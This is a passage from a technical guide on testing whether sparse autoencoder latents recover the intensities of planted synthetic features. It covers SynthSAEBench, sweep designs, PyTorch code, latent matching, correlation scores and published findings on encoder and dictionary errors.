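A correlation of 0.99 is no evidence that a latent measures intensity if the planted intensities span a narrow range. Leaving out inputs without the feature removes the on-off component, but the remaining intensities may be too similar to distinguish one kind of distortion from another. Suppose every intensity lies between 4 and 5. An L1 autoencoder that subtracts 0.5 outputs 3.5 and 4.5 at the two ends. An encoder that multiplies by 0.89 outputs 3.56 and 4.45, which is almost the same. At an intensity of 1, the outputs would be 0.5 and 0.89, which are easy to tell apart. The data therefore need to include weak instances as well as strong ones.

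If an encoder never outputs negative values, its latents cannot match negative intensities. With O'Neill and colleagues' settings, a latent that reproduced every positive intensity exactly and output zero for the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true intensity. Using only positive intensities gives a fairer test of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench is the most elaborate public generator of this kind. Its standard model uses 16,384 random directions, which a short optimisation pushes slightly further apart. The firing rates are Zipfian, so a few features are common and most are rare, with base rates ranging from 40 percent down to 0.05 percent.

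To decide which features fire, the generator draws a normally distributed number for each feature and compares it with a threshold set to give the desired firing rate. The numbers are weakly correlated, so some features fire together more often than they would by chance. With the standard settings, the correlation between two features' numbers is typically about 0.05.

The generator also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has one root feature and three levels below it, with four children under each parent. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". These rules would make children fire less often, so the generator raises their initial firing probabilities.

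The intensities come from a Gaussian distribution with negative draws set to zero. The mean falls from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest. The standard deviations vary by feature and average about 0.58. The generator then multiplies each child's intensity by the ratio of its parent's intensity to the parent's mean. For example, if a parent with a mean of 5 has an intensity of 6, a child's draw of 4.5 becomes 5.4. This scaling raises r from about 0.13 to about 0.18 for a child directly under a root. The saved intensities have to include all these adjustments.

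Even so, the intensity varies less than the interference. The activations have an average length of 28, so the dot product with one feature's direction contains interference with a standard deviation of about 1, nearly twice that of the intensity. Among inputs that contain the feature, the regression dilution formula gives a slope of only about 0.25 for the best straight-line estimate of intensity from this dot product. A good encoder might therefore output a value close to the feature's average intensity whenever the feature is present.

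The benchmark's standard scores would not reveal this. They measure reconstruction quality, decoder cosine, the number of distinct features that the latents match, firing accuracy, and the numbers of active and dead latents (latents that never fire). The "mean correlation coefficient" compares decoder directions and does not involve latent values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's software also reports a shrinkage score, but this is the same kind of length ratio that Wright and Sharkey used. The generator produces a true intensity for every feature, but no standard score compares it with the matching latent's value. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check other benchmarks, and its measure of true quality is also based on firing alone.

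Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how a wider spread affects these scores. They gave all features the same standard deviation, raised it from 0.5 to 10, and trained each autoencoder to use about 25 latents per input. In every kind of autoencoder, firing F1 fell and decoder cosine rose. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. They attribute this result to high variance, which makes the directions more prominent but also produces weak instances that are hard to tell from interference. At high standard deviations, L1 autoencoders had the best decoder cosine, which surprised them and which they could not explain. With the standard settings and the same number of active latents, L1 autoencoders had the lowest decoder cosine of the five kinds trained, at 0.60 compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for the others.

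The ablation changes more than the spread of intensities, so its results are harder to interpret. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative and become zero. The remaining intensities average 9.9, more than double the original mean, and their r is about 0.7. Each activation also contains fewer features, which could itself make directions easier to learn. The paper counts a feature as firing whenever the on-off draw selects it, even if its intensity then becomes zero. If the scoring code uses this definition, part of the fall in F1 comes from firings that add nothing to the activation.

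A moderate standard deviation avoids most of this. At a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2, only about 1 percent of draws become zero, and r is 0.42. The best slope in the dilution calculation rises from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, so the latent values can vary much more with intensity.

### Sweeping one feature's intensity

Random samples contain few examples at any exact intensity, and other features may vary along with the one being studied. A sweep solves both problems. After training the autoencoder on ordinary samples, the experimenter chooses one feature and sets its intensity to each value on a grid while drawing the other features at random. The matching latent's average output at each grid point gives the response curve. Matching latents to features and scoring the curve are separate steps.

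The grid should include zero, to measure false firing, and closely spaced points around the expected threshold or offset. A few points above the highest training intensity show whether the curve continues in a straight line.

The sweep is worth running twice, once with the feature alone and once with other features active. When the feature is alone, the activation is the chosen direction multiplied by its intensity, so any curvature or offset comes from the autoencoder and not from other features in the input. A TopK autoencoder may look better in this case than on ordinary data, because a weak feature doesn't have to compete with stronger ones.

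Inputs with only one active feature are also unusual. If an average of five features fire independently in each training sample, only about 3 percent of samples contain exactly one. The autoencoder's biases adapt to the average contribution of all the features, most of which is missing when one feature appears alone. An offset measured on isolated features is therefore weaker evidence of an L1 penalty's effect if it disappears when other features are present.

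To vary one feature's intensity while others are present, the experimenter draws a large set of backgrounds, each a random combination of the other features, and reuses the same set at every intensity. Differences between intensities then come only from the chosen feature. The spread of latent values at each intensity shows how much the background affects them. Reusing backgrounds also lets the experimenter count how often raising the intensity lowers the latent value against the same background, which an average curve can hide.

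In SynthSAEBench, where features can form a hierarchy, raising a parent feature's intensity without changing its children creates combinations that rarely or never occur in training. Regenerating the children keeps the data realistic, but the curve then includes their effects too. It is simplest to start with features that have no parents or children.

### A recipe to run

The following PyTorch code generates the data and the sweeps for a small experiment:

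```python
import torch

torch.manual_seed(0)
n, d, p, top = 200, 100, 0.025, 4.0

directions = torch.randn(n, d)
directions /= directions.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)

def draw_intensities(samples):
    fires = torch.rand(samples, n) < p
    return fires * top * torch.rand(samples, n)

# One training batch: save g, train on x
g = draw_intensities(4096)
x = g @ directions

def sweep(i, grid, samples=2000, company=True):
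    if company:
        background = draw_intensities(samples)
    else:
        background = torch.zeros(1, n)
    batches = []
    for value in grid:
        g = background.clone()
        g[:, i] = value
        batches.append((value, g @ directions))
    return batches
```

These settings are a reasonable starting point:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 200 features in 100 dimensions |
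| Firing | Independent, 2.5 percent each, an average of five per sample |
| Intensities | Uniform from 0 to 4 (r = 0.58) |
| Latents | 200, with decoder directions of length one |
| TopK autoencoder | k = 5 |
| L1 autoencoder | λ = 1, with squared error summed over dimensions |
| Training | Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.0003, 50,000 fresh batches of 4,096 |
| Sweep grid | 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
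| Repetition | 20 features, 2,000 backgrounds, three training seeds |

The learning rate and the total of about 200 million samples follow Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The batch size, the use of one latent per feature, and the choice of k follow Simon and colleagues. Generating fresh batches takes almost no compute and prevents the autoencoder from memorising a fixed dataset. *Beyond SAEs* makes five passes through a million samples for each synthetic configuration, also so that any failure is unlikely to come from too little data or training.

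With these settings, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 1.15 for the intensities. Averaging over 2,000 backgrounds reduces the uncertainty in a dot product's mean to about 0.01. For the L1 autoencoder, the one-feature formula predicts an offset of 0.5, so the latent should miss the weakest eighth of instances and be 0.5 too low on the rest. The TopK autoencoder should have no constant offset but should miss some weak instances. If the software averages the squared error over the 100 dimensions instead of summing it, λ must be 0.01 to give the same L1 prediction.

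Before running the sweep, the experimenter should check that the autoencoder has learned the feature directions, since a latent that points elsewhere cannot give a fair test of intensity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, when all the features were equally common and about 20 were active at once, a BatchTopK autoencoder learned only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while a TopK autoencoder learned almost all of them from the same data.

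O'Neill and colleagues' experiments suggest a useful control, which is to fix the decoder at the true directions and train only the encoder. If the response curve is still distorted, errors in the decoder directions cannot be the cause.

Decode Research's *Synthetic Data*, the documentation for the software behind SynthSAEBench, describes ready-made components for small experiments of this kind. One component samples the intensities and another stores the feature directions, so a user can change one feature's intensity before computing the activations. For a larger test, the user can generate a version of SynthSAEBench with a mean intensity of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2, without scaling child features by their parents. Training an autoencoder on the standard model takes 15 to 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, so a user can train several kinds of autoencoder with several seeds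 in a day.

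## Matching latents to planted features and scoring the response curve

After training, the experimenter knows the planted features' intensities and the latents' values, but not which latent corresponds to which feature. Feature 112 may correspond to latent 57, or to no latent at all. The experimenter has to pair features with latents before comparing their values, and a bad pairing can make a latent look better or worse than it is at recovering a feature's intensity.

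### Pairing each feature with one latent

The usual method computes a similarity between every feature and every latent. It then chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity, using each feature and each latent at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds this best set without trying every combination. Suppose two features and two latents have these cosine similarities:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
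|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Feature B | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Taking the closest pair first would match A with latent 1 and leave B with latent 2, for a total of 1.35. The Hungarian algorithm matches A with latent 2 and B with latent 1, for a total of 1.70. The second matching represents the whole dictionary more fairly, but it doesn't pair A with its closest latent.

Such conflicts are rare when the autoencoder has learned the directions well, because each feature then has one obvious partner. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between autoencoders trained from different random seeds, and compared one-to-one matching with taking each latent's closest partner. The average similarities followed the same trends under both methods, and the closest-partner average was only slightly higher. Where a latent had a closer partner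 than the one the Hungarian algorithm gave it, that partner already belonged to another pair.

The algorithm makes as many pairs as it can, including bad ones. In 100 dimensions, a latent with a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.3 with the nearest of 200 features. Requiring a minimum absolute cosine, such as 0.9, removes these accidental matches, and the experimenter should report how many features meet it. An average over matched pairs can also leave out most of the planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training 4,096 latents on their 16,384 features, so at least 12,288 features are unmatched and do not affect the matching score.

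### Decoder cosine or activation correlation

A latent can be matched to a planted feature by decoder cosine, which compares their directions, or by the correlation between the latent's values and the feature's intensities. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither kind of similarity constrains the other. Even if two autoencoders reconstruct every input exactly, a latent from one and a latent from the other can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and perfectly matching values.

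If one latent activates on a planted feature's weak instances and another on its strong ones, both can have a decoder cosine of 1 with the feature although neither responds across its full range. If two planted features always occur together at equal intensity, each one's latent correlates perfectly with the other's intensity, so correlation does not determine which latent belongs to which feature.

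Matching by decoder similarity and matching by activation similarity usually agree on good matches. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared latents from two GPT-2 autoencoders and found that, for decoder cosines above 0.5, the two similarity measures had an R² of 0.87. *Beyond SAEs* matched latents across training seeds on CLIP, an image and text model, first by decoder cosine and then by how strongly each latent responded to 50,000 images. Changing the matching method changed the average correlation between latent values by at most about 0.02. The paper reports that its ranking of seven training methods stayed the same on every measure, but its figures show two of them swapping places on decoder cosine.

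Matching by decoder cosine is the better default for testing intensity because it ignores latent values. Matching by correlation chooses the latents that correlate best with the intensities, so reporting those same correlations as the test result favours the autoencoder. An experimenter who matches by correlation should calculate the final scores on new samples.

It is still worth running both matchings and checking the features where they disagree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar check, matching encoder and decoder weights separately and reporting how often the two matchings select the same latent.

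One-to-one matching also undercounts features that several latents share. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built a group of latents for each concept by repeatedly adding the latent that best covered the examples the group had missed. They treat each latent as on or off and deliberately discard its size, so their method tests only detection. To test intensity, an experimenter could add the values of latents that point in nearly the same direction and score the sum alongside the best single latent.

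### Two scores called MCC

Papers often summarise a matching with the "mean correlation coefficient", or MCC, but they use the name for two different scores:

decoder cosine score = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over matched pairs

coefficient correlation score = average of |corr(fⱼ, gᵢ)| over matched pairs

Here wⱼ is latent j's decoder direction, scaled to length one, and dᵢ is the direction of its matched feature. An autoencoder could get a perfect value on the first score even if its encoder never activated any latent.

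The correlation score is the older of the two. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka, who used it to measure how well a method recovers source signals. *Position* applied its name, MCC, to decoder cosine, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso followed it in SynthSAEBench. O'Neill and colleagues use one correlation formula for both latent values and dictionary vectors, so readers have to check which of these a result describes. *Beyond SAEs* calls decoder cosine DCS and the correlation score MCC, and the two can differ noticeably (0.98 and 0.83 for one of its L1 autoencoders).

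*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses MCC in the correlation sense and explains why a low score is hard to interpret. The decoder directions might be right while the encoder activates the wrong latents, or the directions might be wrong while the encoder partly compensates through related latents. The paper therefore also reports decoder cosine, support precision (the share of active latents whose features are present) and support recall (the share of present features whose latents are active).

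High correlation scores can also be misleading. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested several recovery scores on artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance. When the true factors were strongly correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for encoders that mixed them together. With many outputs and few samples, it also rose for encoders that produced random numbers. The score expected by chance scales roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m outputs and n samples. With 4,096 latents, that is about 0.13 for 1,000 samples and 0.013 for 100,000.

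Rare features need more samples than this formula suggests. A feature that is active on one input in 2,000 may occur only once in a small sample, and any latent that fires only on that input will have a correlation of 1 with the feature. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares latents across language models, requires both latents to fire at least ten times in one of its matching controls. Klotz and colleagues correct for chance by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, and this correction also works for planted features.

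### Perfect matches that never fire

Bal found that a latent can match a feature's direction almost exactly and still never respond to it. In the toy network described earlier, the better of two TopK autoencoders had a matching latent, with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, for each of the 22 features that the network represents. For two of these features, the matched latents had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 but did not fire on any of 500 inputs that contained only the feature.

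The cause was that the toy network represented some pairs of features in nearly opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The autoencoder learned one latent for this pair, pointing towards feature 1. It fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, because feature 8 made its pre-activation negative. The matching score used the absolute value of the cosine, so the latent scored as an excellent match for both features.

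Taking the absolute value of the cosine suits methods whose outputs can have either sign, but it is wrong for latents and intensities that are never negative. Using signed cosine would have ruled out the match with feature 8. Bal also let several features share a best latent to make collisions like this one visible. One-to-one matching would have given feature 8 some other latent, and the experimenter would have seen a poor match without learning why.

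Signed cosine doesn't exclude every silent latent. In the weaker autoencoder, which had 13 active latents per input, one feature's matched latent had a cosine of 0.924 but was so close to the TopK cutoff that whether it ever fired depended on the software version. Of this autoencoder's 22 features, 17 were matched to silent latents, but the paper identifies only one of those 17 matches as passing the 0.90 minimum. Bal's abstract is therefore misleading when it reports that up to 77 percent of recovered features had silent latents. In a later, more controlled run, 18 features passed the minimum, and three of their latents were silent.

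Measuring how often the matched latent is nonzero on inputs that contain the feature finds all these cases, and requires only one pass through the encoder. The expected fraction can be below 1, and is about seven-eighths with the recipe's L1 settings. The check is more informative on ordinary mixtures than on inputs like Bal's, which contained one feature each, because a TopK latent is more easily selected when only one feature is present.

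A latent that fires on every input would also pass, so the experimenter needs the false-firing rate too. If a feature is present on one input in 2,000, and its latent fires on all of those inputs and on 1 percent of the others, only about 5 percent of the latent's firings are correct. Some of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90 percent of their latents on each input. That would produce high firing fractions, but their precision was only about 0.1.

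The following code continues the earlier recipe. It matches by signed cosine and calculates both firing rates, along with the correlation on inputs that contain the feature:

```python
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

# W_dec has one unit-length column per latent
# encode(x) returns the latent values
cosine = (directions @ W_dec).detach().numpy()
features, latents = linear_sum_assignment(cosine, maximize=True)

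g = draw_intensities(100_000)
f = encode(g @ directions).detach()

for i, j in zip(features.tolist(), latents.tolist()):
    present = g[:, i] > 0
    fired = (f[present, j] > 0).float().mean()
    false_firing = (f[~present, j] > 0).float().mean()
    pair = torch.stack([f[present, j], g[present, i]])
    pearson = torch.corrcoef(pair)[0, 1]
    print(i, j, cosine[i, j], fired, false_firing, pearson)
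```

Each feature occurs on about 2,500 of these inputs. The correlation is undefined if a latent never fires or always has the same value.

### How well a simple switch would score

One way to score a matched latent is to correlate its value with the feature's intensity over all inputs. The previous section showed how well a latent for a rare feature can score on this test by only turning on and off with the feature, and the same calculation works for features of any frequency.

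Let b be the switch's value, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Let p be the feature's firing rate, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of its intensity when present. Then:

Cov(b, g) = p(1 − p)m

Var(b) = p(1 − p)

Var(g) = p(s² + (1 − p)m²)

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the switch's correlation with intensity:

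√(1 − p) · m / √(s² + (1 − p)m²)

For rare features, this reduces to the earlier formula, 1/√(1 + r²). With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the switch scores about 0.995 for a rare feature and 0.992 for one present on 40 percent of inputs. With the recipe's settings, it scores 0.86.

A latent can therefore score below the switch even if it measures intensity much better. Suppose a latent for a rare feature outputs exactly the right intensity but randomly misses a fifth of the feature's occurrences. Its correlation over all inputs is √0.8, or 0.89. If the feature's intensity has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the switch would easily beat this score by detecting the feature perfectly, despite having no information about intensity. Any report of a correlation over all inputs should include the switch's score for comparison.

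Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, makes the problem worse. Every input without the feature ties for the lowest rank, so the difference between absent and present outweighs all the differences among the present inputs. For a feature present on 2.5 percent of inputs, a latent that only switches on and off with the feature has a Spearman correlation of 0.9999 with the feature's intensity, however widely the intensities vary.

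The experimenter should score the inputs that contain the feature separately. If a latent acts as a switch, taking one fixed value whenever the feature is present, its correlation with intensity on these inputs is undefined. The scoring should include inputs that contain the feature but don't activate the latent, with the latent's value counted as zero. *SharedSAE* keeps zeros in its correlations for a similar reason, because leaving them out would hide a real difference between two models when a latent fires in only one of them.

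Interference limits the correlation achievable on these inputs, so the dot product of the activation with the true feature direction is a useful second baseline. Its correlation with intensity should be about 0.92 with the recipe's settings but only about 0.5 with SynthSAEBench's. An encoder can do somewhat better than this baseline by adjusting its row to avoid common interfering features. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore be respectable on SynthSAEBench but poor on the recipe's data.

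### Four curves and their scores

No single number describes a response curve, even on the right inputs. The table gives invented average latent values at intensities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An L1 penalty can produce the first curve, and a JumpReLU threshold can produce the third. The last column also includes inputs without the feature, assuming that the feature is rare and the latent never fires when it is absent.

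| Curve | Latent values | Pearson | Spearman | Slope | Intercept | Pearson, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.98 |
| Scaled | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hard threshold | 0, 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.4 | −1.8 | 0.95 |
| Saturating | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

Neither Pearson nor Spearman correlation detects a constant offset or a scaling error in the latent values, because Pearson correlation doesn't change when values are shifted or rescaled, and Spearman correlation doesn't change as long as their order is preserved. If latent values and intensities are in the same units, the slope and intercept of a straight-line fit identify both errors exactly.

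The hard threshold and the saturation lower both correlations, but the correlations can't distinguish these problems from noise. A noisy latent with a perfectly linear response could also have a Pearson correlation of 0.96. Spearman correlation falls here only because the latent gives the same value to different intensities, to 1 and 2 with the threshold and to 3, 4 and 5 with the saturation.

Fitting a line to these two curves is misleading. The threshold curve matches the true intensity exactly from 3 upward, yet the fitted line has a slope of 1.4. Fitting only the points from 3 to 5 gives the correct slope of 1 and intercept of 0. The experimenter should choose these points by their true intensity, because keeping only nonzero latent values would overestimate weak instances. For the saturating curve, the fitted slope of 0.5 and intercept of 0.9 look like regression dilution, but a plot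 shows that the curve follows the true intensity up to 3 and then stops rising.

An isotonic fit finds the closest curve that never decreases, replacing values that fall as intensity rises with their average. Comparing its R² with that of a straight line helps to separate curvature from disorder. None of the four curves ever falls, so the isotonic fit has an R² of 1 for each and does not reveal any fault by itself. The straight line also has an R² of 1 for the offset and scaled curves, but only 0.92 for the threshold curve and 0.78 for the saturation curve.

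The isotonic fit does show when a latent detects a feature without ranking its strength. In the first section's example, the latent's values were 3, 1 and 2 at intensities of 1, 2 and 4. The closest non-decreasing curve is flat at 2, so it explains none of the variation in those values.

The root-mean-square difference between latent value and intensity doesn't identify the fault either. It is exactly 1 for the offset, threshold and saturating curves, although the offset curve is wrong at every intensity, the threshold curve only for weak instances and the saturating curve only for strong ones. It is 0.66 for the scaled curve.

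Adding the inputs without the feature changes the ranking. The saturating latent gives the same value for intensities of 3 and 5, but its correlation rises from 0.88 to 0.98, above the threshold latent's. A latent that only switched on or off with the feature would score 0.90 on the same data. Comparing these autoencoders only by their correlation over all inputs would therefore lead someone to choose the wrong one for measuring strong features.

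### Choosing a score for each claim

The best score depends on which of the four claims from the first section the experimenter wants to test.

| Claim | What to report | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires when the feature is present | Firing fraction at each intensity; share of firings that are correct | Silence at intensities that matter; frequent firing without the feature |
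| Its value rises with intensity | Spearman correlation where the feature is present; how often raising the intensity lowers the value on the same background | Flat stretches or reversals |
| Its value is a straight line in intensity wherever the feature is present | R² of a straight line and of an isotonic fit; a plot of the curve | A clear gap between the two R² values; a visible bend |
| Its value equals the intensity | Slope, intercept and root-mean-square error | A slope other than 1, an intercept other than 0, or a large error |

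A latent can pass a stronger test over part of its range and fail a weaker one elsewhere. For example, the hard-threshold latent equals the intensity from 3 upward but doesn't detect the feature at 1 or 2. It could be used to steer strong instances, but an alarm based on it would miss weak ones. Reporting the range of intensities over which each claim holds is therefore more useful than reporting a single pass or fail result.

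When features are opposite, a latent can also pass a steering test but fail a detection test. Bal found that one latent never fired for feature 8, yet setting it to a negative value raised feature 8 with little effect on the other features. A monitor based on that latent would never detect feature 8.

The experimenter should score single inputs as well as averages, because the averages on a sweep's curve can have a correlation near 1 with intensity even if individual values are scattered widely. Suppose a latent's average value equals the intensity, but interference gives its values a standard deviation of 0.5, as with the dot product in the recipe. If one input has the feature at intensity 2 and another at 2.5, the latent will rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

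A response curve gives the expected latent value for a known intensity, but someone monitoring a model sees the latent value and has to infer the intensity. With the saturating latent, a value of 3 could mean an intensity of 3, 4 or 5, and the best guess depends on how common each intensity is. The true intensity may also be zero if the latent fired falsely. To show how well latent values indicate intensity, the experimenter can group ordinary inputs by latent value and report the average and spread of the true intensities in each group.

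## What experiments on recovering intensities have found

Several groups have trained sparse autoencoders on data with planted features and measured how well the latent values track the true intensities. The values often track them poorly, and the groups disagree about why. O'Neill and colleagues blame the encoder, which has to estimate every intensity in a single pass. Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary, since a latent that points in the wrong direction cannot give the right feature's intensity however good the encoder is. A user can keep a good dictionary and compute better values with a slower method, but has to retrain the autoencoder if the dictionary is bad.

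### Why one encoder pass cannot be exact

Sparse coding takes a fixed dictionary and searches, separately for each input, for the few intensities that best explain the activation. An encoder is faster because it learns one function and applies it to every input, and the accuracy this loses is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse solution for every activation. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a standard encoder is not expressive enough when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together.

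A small case shows how the proof works. Take three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: A = (0, 1), B = (0.87, −0.5) and C = (−0.87, −0.5). If intensities are positive and at most two features are active, each activation has only one explanation, so a search can find the exact intensities. Now try to choose e, the encoder row for A's latent:

1. When A is present alone at intensity 1, the latent must output 1, so e · A = 1.
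2. When A and B are both present at 1, the latent must still output 1, so e · A + e · B = 1, and e · B must be zero.
3. For the same reason, e · C must be zero.
4. B and C point in different directions within the plane, so the only vector at right angles to both is the zero vector. That contradicts step 1.

A bias does not help, because the output must equal the intensity at every level, which rules out an added constant. O'Neill and colleagues reach the same contradiction for any number of features by comparing matrix ranks. Their proof is for ReLU encoders, but the argument also covers JumpReLU and TopK, which leave the pre-activations of active latents unchanged.

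The four steps use only inputs that contain feature A, so the obstacle concerns the latent's value when A is present, not whether the latent is zero when A is absent. Where overlaps are small, an encoder could therefore detect every feature correctly and still get the intensities wrong.

The theorem rules out exact recovery of every possible sparse input, but it does not give the size of the errors. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier results in which a single pass succeeds on most inputs when the data is random and training starts near the true dictionary. In the example, the errors are large. If the encoder uses A's own direction as its row for A, then A at intensity 1 produces a latent value of 1 when alone, 0.8 when B is present at 0.4, and 0.5 when B is present at 1.

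Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse encoders of this kind, with no sparsity penalty, and find that interference alone can shrink values or remove them. In one example with the same three directions, the true intensities are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the three directions sum to zero. The activation is therefore identical to one with A at 0.4, B at 0.2 and C absent, and no method could recover the original intensities from it. A sparse search would still get closer than the encoder, returning 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues prove that such an encoder recovers the features fully when they are so rare that two almost never occur together.

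### Tests with part of the answer known

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active in each sample. They compared the usual encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer before its output, and with two methods that search for the intensities of each input. One searches only after training, using the autoencoder's dictionary, while the other, full sparse coding, searches throughout training. They scored each method by coefficient correlation.

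- **Known intensities.** They trained both encoders directly on the true intensities. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the autoencoder's encoder.
- **Known dictionary.** They fixed the decoder at the true directions and trained the encoders to reconstruct the activations. The MLPs scored nearly 10 percent higher than the standard encoder, and a search that started from the standard encoder's values scored highest.
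- **Neither known.** The standard autoencoder, the MLP and the search after training all reached similar scores. Full sparse coding scored over 10 percent higher.

The test with known intensities is the clearest evidence against the encoder because it involves no decoder. The result also held with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the gap was slightly larger. But when the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the MLP kept only a slight advantage, which suggests that a better encoder is of limited use without good directions.

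Sparse coding's lead is harder to interpret because half of the planted intensities are negative. As calculated earlier, a latent that outputs zero when its feature is absent and never outputs a negative value cannot score much above 0.73 on these data. O'Neill and colleagues' sparse coding can output negative values. With nothing known in advance, scores ranged from about 0.7 to 0.8, so some of the lead may come from this difference. The comparison between the two encoders avoids this problem because both end in the same kind of nonlinearity.

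A larger encoder can also fail on combinations of features that were missing from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder in a toy problem with three features in two dimensions. Training included two of the three possible pairs of features. The larger encoder recovered the intensities almost perfectly for those pairs, but it encoded every example of the third pair as one of the training pairs. A search is not fitted to training examples, so new combinations are no harder for it than those in the training data.

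### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests only the dictionary. Its harder dataset keeps the 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and the log-normal intensities described earlier, but the features' frequencies range from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, with 20 active on average, which matched the data. TopK learned 43 percent of the feature directions, while the other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size), learned only 7 to 9 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, and almost all the features they learned were among the most frequent.

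An autoencoder with wrong directions can reconstruct activations this well because its dictionary is crowded. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of nearly 0.4 with the closest of 3,200 others. Twenty well-chosen latents can therefore approximate most activations even if none points along a true feature. The values of such latents help reconstruct the activation but don't estimate any planted intensity.

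These data may also be too compressed for anyone to recover the intensities, even with the true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a search using the true dictionary succeeds once the number of dimensions exceeds roughly

2k ln(n/k)

where n is the number of features and k is the number active at once. The next table applies this rule to several datasets in which all features are equally common.

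| Data | Features | Active per input | Dimensions | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, main tests | 16 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, larger test | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 156 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 203 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 47 | 46 |
| *Beyond SAEs*, smallest dictionary | 3,072 | 60 | 768 | 472 |
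| *Beyond SAEs*, largest dictionary | 12,288 | 60 | 768 | 639 |

By this rule, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses about half the dimensions it needs. A TopK autoencoder still learned almost all the directions when the features were equally common. Learning a direction can be easier than reading an intensity, because training can average over many inputs to find a direction, but each intensity must be estimated from a single input. The rule is approximate, and it overstates the number of dimensions needed when feature frequencies are very uneven, because a typical input then draws on a much smaller set of common features.

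### Replacing the encoder with a search

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by running the same search with different dictionaries. Their algorithm, FISTA, minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. It starts with every intensity at zero, then repeatedly changes them all slightly to reduce the error, subtracts a small constant from each, and sets any negative results to zero. Because it revises all the intensities together, it can correct for overlap. When the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the encoder gives 0.5 for both A and B, FISTA with a very small penalty would return about 1 for each.

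They planted intensities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, with ten features active in the main experiments.

| Dictionary | Source of the values | Coefficient correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | At least 0.95, from 50 to 10,000 features |
| Learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates | FISTA | About 0.98 with 100 features and enough data; about 0.3 with 10,000 |
| Taken from an autoencoder | The autoencoder's encoder | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
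| Taken from an autoencoder | FISTA | About 0.15 to 0.4, except for TopK |

The last two rows are the main evidence that the dictionary is at fault. FISTA made little difference to the score, but it should have raised it if the encoder were the only problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also checked whether they had chosen a bad penalty for FISTA. With 5,000 features, the best penalty raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true directions.

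More training data did not help the autoencoders. With 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 100,000. The dictionary learned with FISTA improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples. ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed between 0.35 and 0.45, and JumpReLU autoencoders fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.
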